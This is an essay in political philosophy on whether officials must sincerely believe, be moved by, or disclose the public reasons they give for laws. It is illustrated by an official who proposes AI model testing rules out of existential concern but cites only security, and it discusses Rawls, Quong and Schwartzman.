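# Must officials believe the public reasons they give? Sincerity in public reason and security justifications for AI rules

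## The question and an official with two reasons

Public reason is an idea in political philosophy about how people who disagree deeply over religion, morality and the good life may rightly make laws for one another. Its defenders, called public reason liberals, hold that a coercive law needs a justification that the people under it have reason to accept. They disagree about what this requires of the person who offers the justification. John Rawls, the American philosopher who did most to shape the modern idea, held in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997) that those who exercise political power must sincerely believe that their reasons are sufficient. Some later writers also require that the reasons motivate the speaker. Others require only that speakers be honest about where they stand, and a few doubt that sincerity should be a strict requirement.

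The disagreement is easiest to see when someone has two reasons for a law and gives only one. Suppose a ministry official drafts a rule that no company may release an AI model above a certain size until the model has passed government tests. Her main reason is existential concern, the belief that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity. In public she gives only a security reason, that untested models could help criminals mount cyberattacks, help someone develop weapons, or give a rival state a military advantage.

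In invented units, the rule's burdens (delayed products, fees, and the occasional firm that gives up) total 10, and she estimates its benefit in protecting against catastrophe at 50. Both figures stay the same in all four cases, which differ in what she thinks of the security reason.

| Case | Security benefit, by her estimate | Less the cost of 10 | What else holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | +4 | Both reasons move her |
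| 2 | 14 | +4 | Only the existential concern moves her |
| 3 | 6 | −4 | The security benefit is real but insufficient |
| 4 | 0 | −10 | Her audience believes the benefit is 14 |

In Case 1, the official drafted the rule partly because she was worried about cyberattacks. In Case 2, she agrees that the security argument is good enough, but it played no part in her decision. Without the fear of catastrophe, she would have spent the year on something else. In Case 3, she can truthfully say that the tests will prevent some attacks, but she thinks this benefit alone would not justify the rule. In Case 4, she thinks the tests would prevent no attacks, and she gives the security reason anyway because her listeners find it convincing.

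She wants the rule in all four cases, since 50 alone exceeds 10, and she could give the same speech, word for word, in each. The numbers only illustrate this structure. Nobody can measure these quantities exactly, and a real official would have vague ranges in mind. The numbers also represent only her beliefs, so in Case 4 her audience may be right about the tests and she may be wrong.

### Why a law needs justifying to the people it binds

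The testing rule is coercive. A company that ignores it faces a fine or a court order, and the state will use force if the company ignores those too. The usual argument that this calls for a special kind of defence starts from respect. In Charles Larmore's version, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Public Reason*, someone who secures obedience by threats alone treats other people as things to push into place and bypasses their capacity to weigh reasons. To respect them, she must have a justification that holds for them as much as for her. Other liberals presume that liberty is the norm and coercion needs defending, as Joel Feinberg does in a passage quoted in the same encyclopedia's entry *Public Justification*.

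Both starting points can be disputed. Some state decisions coerce nobody, such as which marriages to recognise or how to spend the proceeds of a lottery, yet they also seem to need a public defence. Respect may also require something different. Paul Billingham, in *Convergence Justifications Within Political Liberalism*, cites William Galston's view that we respect others by offering them "what we take to be our true and best reasons". If Galston is right, the official owes it to the public to disclose her fear of catastrophe, whether or not they accept it as a reason. Billingham holds that respect instead requires explaining the coercion to the person subject to it, in terms that person can accept. Much of the dispute about sincerity stems from this disagreement.

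Public reason liberals side with the listener. Their central notion is public justification, which means showing each person bound by a law that he or she has sufficient reason to accept it. According to the encyclopedia's entry on public justification, a coercive law *L* is justified to a public *P* if and only if every member *i* has a sufficient reason, *Rᵢ*, to endorse it. A reason is sufficient when something supports it and nothing defeats it, so even a widely shared reason can be insufficient. For example, everyone might accept justice for the poor as a reason for a new anti-poverty programme, but that reason would not justify the programme if another scheme reduced poverty more effectively. The official's four cases avoid this complication by assuming that no better rule is available.

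The condition concerns the reasons people have, and a person can have a reason that nobody has ever put to her. A law might therefore meet the condition even if its sponsor lies about why she wants it, so a theory of justified laws does not yet tell us how officials should talk. Most theorists also idealise. They ask what reasons a person would have with better information and fewer mistakes in reasoning, rather than counting whatever she happens to believe. So the audience's belief in Case 4 does not by itself show that the audience has a reason to accept the rule. If the tests are useless against attackers, the belief is an error that idealisation removes.

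Rawls objects to basing political arguments simply on the whole truth as one sees it, because free institutions normally produce lasting disagreement about that truth, even among people who reason well. He uses the term "comprehensive doctrine" for a religious, moral or philosophical outlook that reasonable fellow citizens may reject. Reasonable citizens, in his sense, are ready to propose fair terms of cooperation and to keep to them if others do, and they accept that conscientious people will go on disagreeing. Catholicism is a comprehensive doctrine, and so is utilitarianism, the theory that right action produces the most overall welfare. Rawls insists that secular moral philosophy has the same standing as religion for the purposes of politics.

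Public reason is the practice of arguing about politics from considerations that all reasonable citizens could accept, and each such consideration is a public reason. Rawls takes examples from the preamble to the United States Constitution, including justice, the general welfare and the common defence. The official's security reason easily fits that list. Her existential concern is harder to classify because it is neither a creed nor a moral theory, yet many reasonable people reject it.

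### Shared reasons and separate ones

On the consensus view, only reasons that citizens can share can justify a law. Suppose residents are debating a lower speed limit outside the school on their street. Every household can see that cars injuring children is a reason for the limit, including the households that drive most and have no children. They may still weigh that reason differently and disagree about the limit.

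That last point separates two versions of the view, which the encyclopedia's entry on public reason calls strong and weak consensus. Strong consensus requires everyone to accept the law for the same reason. Weak consensus, which most consensus theorists hold, lets citizens rely on different reasons as long as everyone can recognise each of them as a valid consideration that gives the law plausible support. *Accessibility, Pluralism, and Honesty*, which defends the consensus side, gives the example of an unconditional basic income. One official favours it because it would promote political equality, while another doubts that it would. Both think political equality matters, so they have a shared basis for arguing about the policy.

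The convergence view holds that a law is justified when each citizen has sufficient reason for it, even if they share none of those reasons. The entry on public justification illustrates this with a trade between someone who has apples and wants bananas and someone who has bananas and wants apples. Each has a reason to trade, but neither needs to share the other's reason and may not even know it. Billingham gives the example of a law that utilitarians support because it increases utility, Christians because it accords with the Bible, and followers of the philosopher T. M. Scanlon because it passes the test of their contractualist theory. The formula for public justification permits both readings, since it doesn't specify whether the *Rᵢ* must match.

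The choice between the views changes what the official may offer. The consensus view requires a reason that all reasonable citizens could recognise, whereas the convergence view requires only that each citizen have some reason, even if the official thinks it mistaken. Convergence therefore lets her offer a wider range of reasons, but it raises an awkward question about what she is doing when she recommends an argument she rejects.

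### Four things sincerity might mean

People who say that an official should be sincere about her reasons may be asking for any of four things, which are easy to confuse.

They may want her to believe the reason she gives. This is the demand in Rawls's principle of legitimacy, which requires the official to believe that her reasons are sufficient, and not only that they count for something. In Case 3 she thinks that security supports the rule, but not that it is a sufficient reason for it.

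They may want the reason she gives to be the one that moves her. *Motive Matters* contrasts people who disagree "for good reasons" with people who merely have good reasons to offer when they disagree. Its example is a person who opposes affirmative action out of dislike of black people, and who would not oppose it, or not as strongly, without that dislike. This person might recite every respectable argument against the policy but, according to the paper, would still not be a reasonable citizen engaged in public reasoning. The example is persuasive, though partly because the motive is so ugly. The official in Case 2 also argues from a consideration that does not move her, but her motive is to keep everyone alive. Someone who condemns the bigot need not condemn her, unless it is wrong in itself to argue from a reason that is not one's motive.

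A further demand is that the official disclose her other reasons. In *Judicial Sincerity*, Micah Schwartzman (2008) distinguishes disclosure from belief, since a speaker can believe everything she says and still leave out something that candour requires. He imagines a judge who must write the opinion of a three-member court. The judge thinks two legal reasons are each enough to support the outcome, and he would prefer to rest the decision on one of them. Case 1 has nearly the same form, but a critic could point out that the official withholds the reason that weighs most with her, whereas nothing in Schwartzman's example makes either of the judge's reasons the main one.

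Finally, people may want her to offer only shared reasons. Billingham identifies two duties that follow if the consensus view is correct. Citizens must provide public reasons when they advocate a law, and they must not support a law for which they have only non-public reasons. If the demand for shared reasons is taken as a rule about which arguments a speaker may use, it restricts only the content of those arguments, and a speaker who believes none of them could still comply.

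Public reason also requires less silence than its name suggests. Under what Rawls calls the proviso, anyone may bring a comprehensive doctrine into political debate at any time, provided that proper political reasons sufficient to support the proposal are given in due course. So even if the official's existential concern counted only as a private creed, his theory would not require her to hide it. She may have tactical reasons for saying nothing, such as fear of ridicule or of losing votes, but she cannot claim that public reason required her silence.

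The four cases separate these demands. In all four, the official states a public reason and withholds her other reason, so the cases don't differ in sharing or disclosure. Cases 1 and 2 differ only in motive. In Case 3 she no longer believes that security is enough, and in Case 4 she no longer believes that it counts at all.

The demands are easy to confuse in Rawls's own wording. He writes that officials realise the ideal of public reason when they "act from and follow" it and explain to other citizens their reasons for supporting fundamental positions. "Act from" sounds like a point about motive, and "their reasons" could mean the reasons they actually have or the ones they are prepared to stand behind. The principle of legitimacy refers only to belief. To hold the official to Rawls's standard, a reader has to decide which of these phrases states it.

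### Whom public reason binds

Rawls applies public reason only to the public political forum, which consists of judges in their decisions, government officials (especially chief executives and legislators), and candidates for office and those who run their campaigns. It applies most strictly to judges. The media are outside the forum, as are churches, universities and scientific societies, which belong to what he calls the background culture. So if the official had spent the previous year at a university, publishing papers on how AI might end humanity, Rawls's restrictions would have applied to her only once she took public office and argued for law.

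Public reason applies differently to ordinary citizens, who mostly vote for representatives rather than laws. Rawls asks them to think of themselves as if they were legislators, to consider which statutes they could support with suitable reasons, and to reject officials and candidates who violate public reason. He describes this as a moral duty and says a legal one would be incompatible with freedom of speech.

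The duty applies to an official who drafts rules inside a ministry, even though she is less prominent than a legislator. *Accessibility, Pluralism, and Honesty* lists ministers and civil servants beside members of parliament and judges because they all influence political outcomes far more than an ordinary citizen does. But the entry on public reason reports that several convergence theorists, and some who want public debate to be as open as possible, would let citizens and perhaps elected officials argue without this restraint.

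Read strictly, Rawls's theory might not govern what the official says about her rule, because he confines public reason to constitutional essentials, such as voting rights and basic liberties, and to matters of basic justice, such as the distribution of income and wealth. A testing rule for software looks like ordinary regulation, and on ordinary questions he lets legislators vote on their wider convictions without justifying the vote by public reason. Only the everyday morality of lying and misleading would then apply to her. Critics doubt that anyone can draw this line, because almost everything a government does affects somebody's liberties or resources. Jonathan Quong, a leading consensus theorist, extends the requirement of public justification to all laws, so on his view it covers the official's rule even if the rule is ordinary regulation.

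## The consensus view and Quong's principle of sincerity

If Quong is right that every law needs public justification, the official's testing rule needs it too, even if she calls the rule ordinary regulation. Rawls sets two tests for the proper use of political power. Those who use it must "sincerely believe" that the reasons they would give for their actions are good enough, and they must have decent grounds for thinking that their fellow citizens could reasonably accept those reasons too.

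A zealot who is certain that God commands a law may pass the test of belief, but he fails the test of acceptance because many reasonable people have no reason to accept his justification. A cynic who picks a respectable argument she thinks worthless may pass the test of acceptance, but she fails the test of belief. Rawls also writes of the reasons people *would* offer if they had to state them as officials, so the tests apply even to someone who never makes a speech. For example, an official who hides a rule in the annex of a long bill still needs reasons she could honestly give.

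To meet Rawls's test of acceptance, the proposer must think it at least reasonable for others to accept the terms as free and equal citizens, "and not as dominated or manipulated". The others need not actually agree. Support that a politician wins through a scare campaign doesn't count, because it is won by manipulation.

Rawls extends sincerity from speech to voting. When the political arguments on a question seem evenly balanced, a judge may not break the tie with her own politics, nor a citizen with her religion. The citizen must vote for the ordering of political values that she sincerely thinks most reasonable. If officials vote sincerely and in accordance with public reason, the result binds the losers even if it is mistaken. The losers therefore have a direct interest in the winners' honesty. They must obey a law they argued against, and this is fair partly because the winners exercised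 judgment and did not simply outnumber them.

In *Public Deliberation, Public Reason, and Concern for Truth*, Weithman (2025) gives sincere judgment a similar role. He follows the philosopher Samuel Freeman in describing Rawls's ideal as a democracy in which people deliberate together and then vote their "sincere and informed judgments" about the common good. Weithman reserves "public deliberation" for exchanges in which participants argue in good faith and know that the others do too. But he stipulates good faith rather than arguing that citizens owe it, so his article does not settle how much sincerity public reason requires.

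Weithman's main subject is truth. Joshua Cohen and David Estlund read Rawls as keeping claims of truth out of public reason, because Rawls calls his own theory reasonable and declines to call it true. Weithman replies that Rawls was restraining only himself, as the presenter of a theory. On his reading, citizens may assert what they believe to be true, so long as they don't assume that its truth alone makes it a public reason, and true empirical claims can be public reasons. This matters because the official's security reason combines a factual claim with a value hardly anyone disputes, protecting the public from attack. To believe her reason sufficient, she must also believe that the tests would prevent enough attacks to justify the burden they impose.

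### Civility and the proviso

Rawls calls the duty to explain oneself in public reason the duty of civility. Officials fulfil it by explaining their positions on fundamental questions through the political conception of justice *they* regard as most reasonable. This is demanding because several conceptions are reasonable in Rawls's sense. An official who chose whichever one best suited her audience would still draw on public values in each argument, but she would not be explaining her position through the conception she considers most reasonable.

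Rawls's account of public justification combines the same two elements. It is argument addressed to others that starts "from premises we accept and think others could reasonably accept". He rejects justifying a law to one group after another, "here and there until all are covered", because he wants a basis of justification that all citizens can share.

The proviso, which lets people bring in a comprehensive doctrine if sufficient public reasons follow in due course, leaves this standard in place. Rawls sets no rules about how people express the doctrine, which need not be logical or supported by evidence. He thinks only practice and good sense can settle when the public reasons must be given. A senator may preach a sermon in favour of a bill, and the sermon may move people and show them where the senator stands, but political values must still justify the bill.

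### What Quong adds

Rawls leaves it unclear when others "might reasonably accept" a reason. Quong gives a stricter formula in his book *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011), which he calls the principle of justificatory sincerity. Tyndal (2019), in *Public Reason, Non-Public Reasons, and the Accessibility Requirement*, sets out its conditions for a citizen A who endorses a proposal X and a fellow citizen B:

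1. A reasonably believes that his own support for X is justified.
2. He also reasonably believes that B has a justification for supporting it.
3. In politics, A offers B only those arguments for X that he reasonably believes B would be justified in accepting.

B owes A the same in return.

The condition about A's own justification rules out a legislator who backs a bill he thinks indefensible in exchange for a vote on something else. The word "reasonably" also rules out someone who has talked himself into a belief without decent grounds.

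The condition about B's justification matters most, and B's assent is not enough to meet it. *Public Reason. The Consensus and the Convergence View* (Baccarini 2014) quotes Quong as saying that sincerity forbids us to advocate laws we don't believe we can justify to others, "regardless of what those others may themselves believe". A must judge for himself whether B's reasons justify the law. If B welcomes the law because of a mistake, A may not treat her approval as a justification.

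The condition about arguments governs what A says to B. A may think that B has an excellent but dull reason to support a law, and be tempted to give her a bad reason because it is more exciting. Quong forbids this even though the law itself is justified to her.

None of the conditions mentions motive or states that A must rely on the argument he offers to B. Taken literally, they would let the official use her fear of catastrophe to meet the condition about her own justification, and then offer the public a different argument. A strict consensus theorist would object because, as Tyndal describes the consensus view, a person may endorse a coercive law only on the basis of public reasons. This restricts what she relies on as well as what she says.

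Billingham thinks the condition about B requires A to know too much, since A can hardly form a reasonable belief about what justifies a law to each of several million strangers. He would require only that A not believe the law is unjustifiable to B. This change matters most to someone who expects people to have different reasons and cannot survey them all. A consensus theorist needs it less, because if the same reason is available to every reasonable citizen, A can judge that one reason without investigating each person's beliefs.

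The condition also does not require B to agree with the law. In *Reasons For a Liberalism Without Perfection*, an interview with Marshall, Quong distinguishes justificatory disagreements, which occur within a shared framework, from foundational ones, where the parties have no common standard for assessing each other's claims. An atheist and a devout Catholic arguing about premarital sex are likely to have a foundational disagreement. Reasonable people arguing about justice share at least the ideal of fair cooperation between free and equal citizens. So if a company accepts the value of public safety but thinks the testing rule gives it too much weight, its objection does not show that the rule is unjustified to it in Quong's sense. Billingham considers this too lenient. In his example, Belinda accepts equality as a value but thinks that an egalitarian law restricts freedom too much. He denies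 that appealing to a value she shares is enough to justify the law to her when, by her own weighing, she has decisive reason to reject it.

### Manipulation and respect

Quong gives two grounds for requiring sincerity. One is that it separates public reason from rhetoric and manipulation. A speaker who wanted only agreement could use a false statistic, or a fallacy the listener was unlikely to notice, as long as it worked. To justify something to a listener, a speaker must be trying to show the listener a reason the listener really has, and she can't be trying to do this if she believes there is no such reason. This explains why a listener who discovers the deception feels wronged even if she still likes the law. Billingham describes the simplest case, in which Betty thinks a law is justified because of information that Alf knows is false, and Alf relies on her error when he presents the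 law as justified.

The other ground is civic friendship, by which Quong means a relationship in which citizens respect each other as free and equal. Tyndal borrows Scanlon's phrase "a locus of reasons" to describe a person as someone who can weigh considerations and act on them. Force and trickery both bypass that capacity. Respect requires citizens to treat one another as able to respond. A critic who refutes a reason the official believes in gives her cause to change her mind, but if she already thinks the reason is bad, the critic's honest effort cannot persuade her and will only send her looking for another reason that works.

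The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on public reason questions whether civic friendship, even if it is valuable, is valuable enough to dictate which types of reason people may use in politics. Friends in private life respect one another without confining their arguments to shared premises. Both of Quong's grounds give a strong case against deceiving people, but a ban on relying on unshared reasons needs a further argument.

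### Alf, Betty and the case against convergence

Quong supplies that argument, and Billingham reconstructs it with Alf and Betty. Suppose a law closes shops on Sundays. Alf supports it solely because God commanded a day of rest. Betty, an atheist, supports it solely because she follows a philosophy on which contemplation matters more than anything else and shopping undermines it. Each thinks the other's doctrine is false. On the convergence view, the law seems justifiable because each of them has a reason for it.

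Alf now asks whether he can sincerely believe that Betty is justified in endorsing the law.

1. His own reason cannot justify it to her, because she reasonably rejects his religion.
2. Her reason cannot justify it to her either, as he sees it. He thinks her philosophy false, so he thinks that it gives nobody a reason to close shops.
3. She has no other reason. Alf must therefore conclude that she is not justified in endorsing the law, although he can see that she believes she is.
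4. If he supports the law anyway, he breaks the condition that he reasonably believe her justified.

Betty can reason the same way about him. In Quong's words, "each person must believe the other is not justified in endorsing" the law. Oddly, neither may sincerely support the law, even though both want it and neither has deceived the other. A shared reason would remove the difficulty. If both thought shop workers needed a common day off, each could believe the other was justified in endorsing the law on that ground.

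Quong's argument depends on the claim that Betty's false premise leaves her unjustified. People often think that someone else is wrong but has good grounds for her belief, so Quong has to explain why Alf cannot think this of Betty. In a longer argument that Baccarini quotes in full, he answers that Alf would need a particular theory of knowledge or value. Some reasonable citizens think that sound justification requires true premises, and a liberal society cannot expect every reasonable citizen to adopt a theory that denies this. Nobody disputes that Alf can say to Betty, "I don't hold your doctrine, but it supports this law." The dispute is over whether he can add, "and you are justified in believing the relevant part of your doctrine". Quong concludes that "as a general rule" convergent justifications will not be sincere, which allows for exceptions, such as a tolerant Alf who does think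 Betty's philosophy well founded by her own standards. Billingham and other convergence theorists reply that it is enough for Alf to see that the law follows from beliefs Betty holds responsibly.

Baccarini has a different worry, that the argument may also undermine the consensus view. Alf and Betty both believe that citizens are free and equal. Alf believes it because he thinks God made everyone in his own image, and Betty derives it from her philosophy. If a false foundation leaves Betty unjustified about Sunday closing, it seems to leave her unjustified about equality as well. Then Alf could not sincerely appeal even to the value they share. Baccarini adds that ordinary people make many mistakes of logic, so a standard that demands sound inferences as well as sound premises would leave few of them justified in anything.

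Quong answers that political liberalism assumes, without explaining how, that all reasonable people are justified in accepting the fundamental political values. Baccarini calls this attitude shallow. He compares it to admiring a husband for providing well for his family while taking care not to find out whether he earns the money as a gangster.

Quong has a stronger defence than the comparison suggests. He told Marshall that his project is to work out what kinds of argument are legitimate among people who already accept a few liberal ideas. He defines reasonable people partly by their acceptance of these ideas, and his theory begins by assuming that they are justified in accepting them. But then Quong excludes convergence through his decision about where public justification starts, not through the principle of sincerity. He lets Alf assume that Betty has good grounds for believing in equality,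 but not that she has good grounds for her view of contemplation. A convergence theorist can accept the whole argument about manipulation and respect and still reject that decision.

### From "do not manipulate" to "use only shared reasons"

Tyndal accepts that public reason may need some sincerity requirement but denies that such a requirement supports a restriction to public reasons. His clearest case concerns manipulation. Ari wants Sky to support a proposal, so he tells her that her existing beliefs commit her to it, even though he knows that those beliefs are badly formed, that the inferences are invalid, and that she lacks sufficient reason to agree. Tyndal agrees that Ari is treating Sky as someone to persuade by any means necessary.

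This is manipulation because Ari knows the argument is bad, whether it draws on scripture or on the general welfare. A minister can manipulate people with doctored crime figures while giving only public reasons, and a preacher who openly states a religious conviction may not be manipulating anyone. A rule against manipulation therefore prohibits different conduct from a rule against unshared reasons.

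Quong could answer that Alf does something similar to Ari if he supports the Sunday law on the basis of a philosophy he thinks false. The cases are similar, but less so once Alf is open about what he thinks, because Betty then knows that he rejects her premise and can discount his recommendation. Rawls allows people to argue from others' doctrines without asserting them, which he calls reasoning from conjecture. Quong allows it too, but only if the speaker believes that sufficient shared reasons also support the law.

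Tyndal's argument about respect depends on the difference between proposing a law and demanding that others comply with it. If Ari demands that Sky obey a rule and does not care whether she has any reason to, he claims authority over her. If he merely argues for the rule from his own convictions, he is telling her what he thinks, and she remains free to reject it. Tyndal thinks this openness has advantages, because others who share Ari's outlook may discover that they have reason to support the proposal, and critics may find the flaw in his argument. Tyndal objects that, on the consensus view, even a citizen who votes for a law that everyone else accepts shows disrespect if her grounds are religious, and she would have to find a different reason to vote the same way.

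The distinction is sound, but it protects less real political speech than Tyndal's examples suggest. He assumes that public justification gives each citizen a kind of veto, so that a proposal fails if anyone lacks sufficient reason to accept it. Under such a system, arguing for a proposal does not impose it on anyone. But actual legislatures decide by majority, and a campaigner who wins the vote has helped to coerce the people who lost. Tyndal acknowledges that majority rule complicates matters and makes the charge of disrespect harder to answer. His example is a popular vote to ban same-sex marriage, in which whether the couples can marry depends on other people's beliefs.

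He also finds a tension between Quong's principle and Rawls's proviso. Someone who offers a religious argument and has no public reason for her proposal can hardly be sincere in promising to give one later. If she has no grounds for expecting to find such a reason, the proviso seems to permit what Quong calls disrespect. Weithman's reading of the proviso eases this tension. He thinks a speaker may postpone stating a public reason, but she must already believe her position is reasonable and be prepared to show that it is, rather than merely hope that a public reason exists. The occasion to show it may never arise. When someone defends racial equality on religious grounds, for example, listeners who know something of her faith may see at once that political values also support her position, so nobody asks for a second argument.

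Tyndal confines his argument to citizens who are not agents of the state. He accepts that one might plausibly hold officials to public reasons when they must decide which laws are justified, but he leaves the question open. The AI official drafts rules that the government will enforce, so her proposals are much closer to demands than a citizen's are, and she cannot rely much on the distinction between the two. Tyndal's point about manipulation applies to officials as well. If she thinks the tests are useless against attackers but tells the public that they will stop cyberattacks, she is appealing to security, one of the most widely shared reasons in politics. A rule that required only shared reasons would allow this, but Quong's condition about arguments would forbid it, because she does not believe that anyone would be justified in accepting her argument.

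## Believing the reason given without disclosing every reason

Quong's principle restricts the arguments an official may offer, but it lets her keep her main reason to herself. Schwartzman thinks such silence is often acceptable. In his 2008 essay on judges, he argues that a judge must believe the reason she publishes is sufficient to justify her decision and must not add reasons she thinks insufficient. If she also discloses everything else she considers relevant, she does more than her duty.

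Schwartzman extended this view to citizens and other officials in *The Sincerity of Public Reason* (2011). In a draft abstract reproduced in the blog post *Two papers on Public Reason* (2010), he requires that political justifications rest on shared reasons and that people present those reasons in public discourse. In the article, he assumes that justification requires shared reasons and refers readers to Quong for a defence. He also rejects a stricter principle that regulates motives and a looser one that requires only private sincerity. The essay on judges leaves open what counts as a reason, so even a convergence theorist could accept its account of sincerity.

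### Sincerity and candour

On Schwartzman's narrow definition, a person who says that *p* is sincere if and only if she intends to say that *p* and believes that *p*. The intention condition deals with slips of the tongue. In his example, someone who admires one judge and despises another mixes up their names and says that the judge she admires is always wrong. She doesn't believe what she said, but she isn't insincere, because she didn't mean to say it.

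Sincerity in this sense does not require certainty. Schwartzman sets aside the philosopher Stuart Hampshire's ideal of sincerity as singleness of mind, which a person lacks if she has reservations or inner conflict about a belief. An official who thinks the tests will probably prevent enough attacks, but worries that they won't, can sincerely say that they probably will. Schwartzman also notes that, strictly speaking, what matters is what the speaker thinks she believes. If an official has repeated the security argument for so long that she thinks she accepts it, she is sincere when she states it, even if she has never really believed it. If she had no decent grounds for the belief, she would fail Quong's requirement that it be reasonable but still meet Schwartzman's definition of sincerity.

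Candour is more ambiguous. The legal scholar David Shapiro uses the word to mean that a judge gives enough information to avoid knowingly misleading anyone about the decision. Scott Idleman, a critic of judicial candour, takes it to mean that the judge discloses everything he believes is relevant to the decision.

Schwartzman uses a story about Saint Athanasius, a fourth-century bishop, to show that a sincere person can lack candour in both senses. Athanasius was rowing on a river when he met his persecutors rowing the other way. They asked where the traitor Athanasius was. "Not far away," he answered, and rowed past them. He was sincere because he believed what he said and meant to say it. But he withheld the fact his pursuers wanted, and he knew his answer would mislead them.

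Other writers might not call him sincere. Sylvie Loriaux, in her introduction to *Sincerity in Politics and International Relations* (2017), a collection she edited with Sorin Baiasu, agrees that sincere people may withhold information. But she counts it as untruthful to conceal part of a situation in order to control what others believe or do. An official who leaves out her main reason so that people will go on thinking the rule is about hackers is insincere by that standard, but sincere though not candid by Schwartzman's. The disagreement is partly about what "sincere" means, and Schwartzman avoids it by asking directly what a judge must disclose and whether the judge must believe it.

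### A judge with two sufficient reasons

In Schwartzman's example, a judge has two sufficient reasons for his decision, one broad and one narrow. He prefers the broad one because it would extend the law in a direction he likes. His two colleagues agree on the outcome but think the broad reason is legally wrong and prefer the narrow one. To keep the court unanimous, the judge publishes the narrow reason and never mentions the broad one. (Schwartzman calls the reasons R1 and R2 but later swaps the labels.)

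The judge is sincere because he believes the narrow reason justifies the outcome. Schwartzman thinks the judge is also candid in the sense of not misleading anyone, since the opinion is accurate about the basis of the court's judgment. But the judge has not disclosed everything he considers relevant.

Schwartzman does not think the judge owes the parties anything more. Because the court is using the state's power against the losing party, they have a claim to a reason that the judge considers adequate and that they can examine for themselves, and the opinion provides one. Publishing the broad reason too, perhaps in a separate concurring opinion, would still benefit the law in general, because lawyers could then debate whether it should develop that way, but the losing party has no right to demand this.

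Schwartzman thinks that requiring judges to give the best reason they have would rule out honest compromise, though he has some sympathy with the stricter view that settling for less is politics. Judges who ranked the available reasons differently could never settle on one that all of them thought sufficient. If judges had to disclose every reason, each explanation could call for a deeper one, and they would have to publish their contempt for a colleague whenever they thought it relevant.

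In a lecture about the essay, Schwartzman describes how Justice Lewis Powell of the United States Supreme Court joined an opinion by Justice Harry Blackmun in a tax case, though Powell reportedly said in private that he would have fired a junior lawyer for writing it. Powell told a clerk that he did not want to upset Blackmun, who was still deciding how to vote in *Bakke*, a major case about affirmative action. Whether Powell violated the duty of sincerity depends on what he believed about Blackmun's reasoning, which readers could not learn from the published opinion. He violated the duty if he thought the reasoning was wrong, but if he thought it was sufficient and would merely have preferred another ground, he met the duty without being fully candid.

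Readers of an appeal court's opinion know that several judges had to agree on the text, so they don't take it as a record of what each judge cared about most. But when the official in Case 1 or 2 explains her own proposal, people will probably assume she is telling them why she made it.

In Case 2 she can sincerely say, "The tests are worth their cost because they will prevent cyberattacks," but not, "I proposed the tests because I was worried about cyberattacks," which she knows is false. The first statement may still lead her listeners to believe the second. If she knows that it will, she has not been candid with them, even in the weaker sense.

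### The principle and its amendment

Schwartzman starts from the idea, which he thinks almost every theory of judging can accept, that a court's decision is legitimate only if the judges have sufficient reasons for it. The parties have presented arguments and expect someone to weigh them, and many never chose to be in court. When Ruth Bader Ginsburg was an appeals judge in Washington, she reported that her court offered litigants an immediate decision if they would forgo a written opinion, and that nobody had accepted in her nearly five years there.

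Schwartzman then argues that judges must publish their reasons. Under Immanuel Kant's hypothetical test, an action that affects other people's rights is wrong if making the principle behind it public would defeat that principle. A judge who secretly followed the rule that criminal defendants always lose would fail this test, because people would resist the rule once they knew of it. Schwartzman finds the test hard to apply because it is unclear how much imagined resistance is enough to fail it, so he requires actual publication instead. If the official could announce her fear of catastrophe without defeating the rule, that reason would pass Kant's test even if she kept quiet about it, but it would not meet a requirement of actual publication.

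The principle of judicial sincerity adds belief. In its original form, adjudication is legitimate only if the judge

1. believes that a reason *R* is sufficient to justify the decision, and
2. makes *R* known to the people whom the decision governs.

As Schwartzman points out, a judge could comply with this by giving one reason she believes in and surrounding it with others she thinks worthless. Suppose the official in Case 1 gave her security reason and added that the tests would create thousands of jobs, which she thinks is nonsense. The public would have a reason she believes sufficient, but they could not tell which of the two it was, and some might support the rule only for the jobs. Schwartzman therefore adds a condition, that the judge

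3. publicly asserts only those reasons that she believes are sufficient to justify the decision.

Judges may still discuss a reason they find insufficient, as long as they do not offer it as their own justification.

Read literally, the amendment is too strict about reasons that are sufficient only in combination. If a rule imposed a burden of 10 and brought benefits of 6 in security and 6 in consumer protection, neither benefit would be sufficient alone, but together they would be. It is more sensible to read the amendment as counting the two as one reason. This does not help the official in Case 3, who gives the public only the security benefit of 6. She would comply if she gave her fear of catastrophe as the sufficient reason and mentioned the prevented attacks as a further benefit, too small to justify the rule by itself.

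### Golding's objection

Martin Golding, a philosopher of law, denies that a judge's belief in the stated reasons affects whether a decision is justified. He agrees that insincerity would be unfortunate but thinks the justification depends on how well the judge has reasoned the decision. If a cynical judge publishes a sound argument, the losing party can still read that argument. Schwartzman accepts that an insincere judge may publish a good reason, and that sincerity doesn't guarantee one.

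Schwartzman replies that a judge is more likely to give a good reason if she thinks it is good than if she thinks it is bad. She cannot check whether a reason is really sufficient except by her own judgment, so the most anyone can ask is that she offer what she believes is sufficient. Schwartzman therefore treats sincerity as the subjective counterpart of the duty to give reasons that really are sufficient.

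This supports a general duty of sincerity, but it doesn't fully answer Golding's objection. A cynical judge takes a wrongful risk with the parties' rights, just as a drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone has taken a wrongful risk with other people's safety. But if the judge's argument happens to be sound, the parties have a sufficient reason to accept her decision, and it seems odd to call it illegitimate because of what she privately thought. The likelihood argument is therefore a better criticism of her conduct than of her ruling. Similarly, if the official in Case 4 is wrong about the tests and they would stop many attacks, the rule may be justified even though her defence of it is dishonest.

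The argument also assumes that the speaker's own belief is a good guide. Suppose every specialist in the ministry thought the tests would stop attacks and only the official doubted it. The reason she disbelieved might then be the one more likely to be true. She could still be honest by attributing that view to the specialists and saying that she does not share it.

### Scrutiny and the reason held back

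Schwartzman's other argument is that public scrutiny can correct a decision only if it addresses the actual grounds for it. Judges who have to publish their reasons take more care over them and often find mistakes while writing. Critics can then point out prejudice or bad logic, and people with information the judge lacked may come forward. A criticism that fails today may persuade an appeal court, or another court decades later. But if the judge publishes something other than her real grounds, critics may waste their effort refuting an argument that her decision doesn't depend on. According to the profile *Micah J. Schwartzman*, he holds that insincere officials disrespect the people they govern and help to corrupt public deliberation, which makes political and legal decisions worse.

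This argument seems to support more disclosure than Schwartzman requires. Suppose a critic shows that the security benefit in Case 1 is 8, not 14. The official's published justification then fails, because 8 is less than the cost of 10. But she still wants the rule, because she puts its benefit against catastrophe at 50. That estimate is her main reason for supporting the rule, and it may be badly wrong, but nobody outside has had a chance to examine it.

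A hidden reason can also shape the details of a rule. A security expert could sensibly propose a cheaper version of the tests that covered only hacking skills. If the official designed the tests mainly to detect models that might escape human control, she would resist the change, and her public argument would not explain why.

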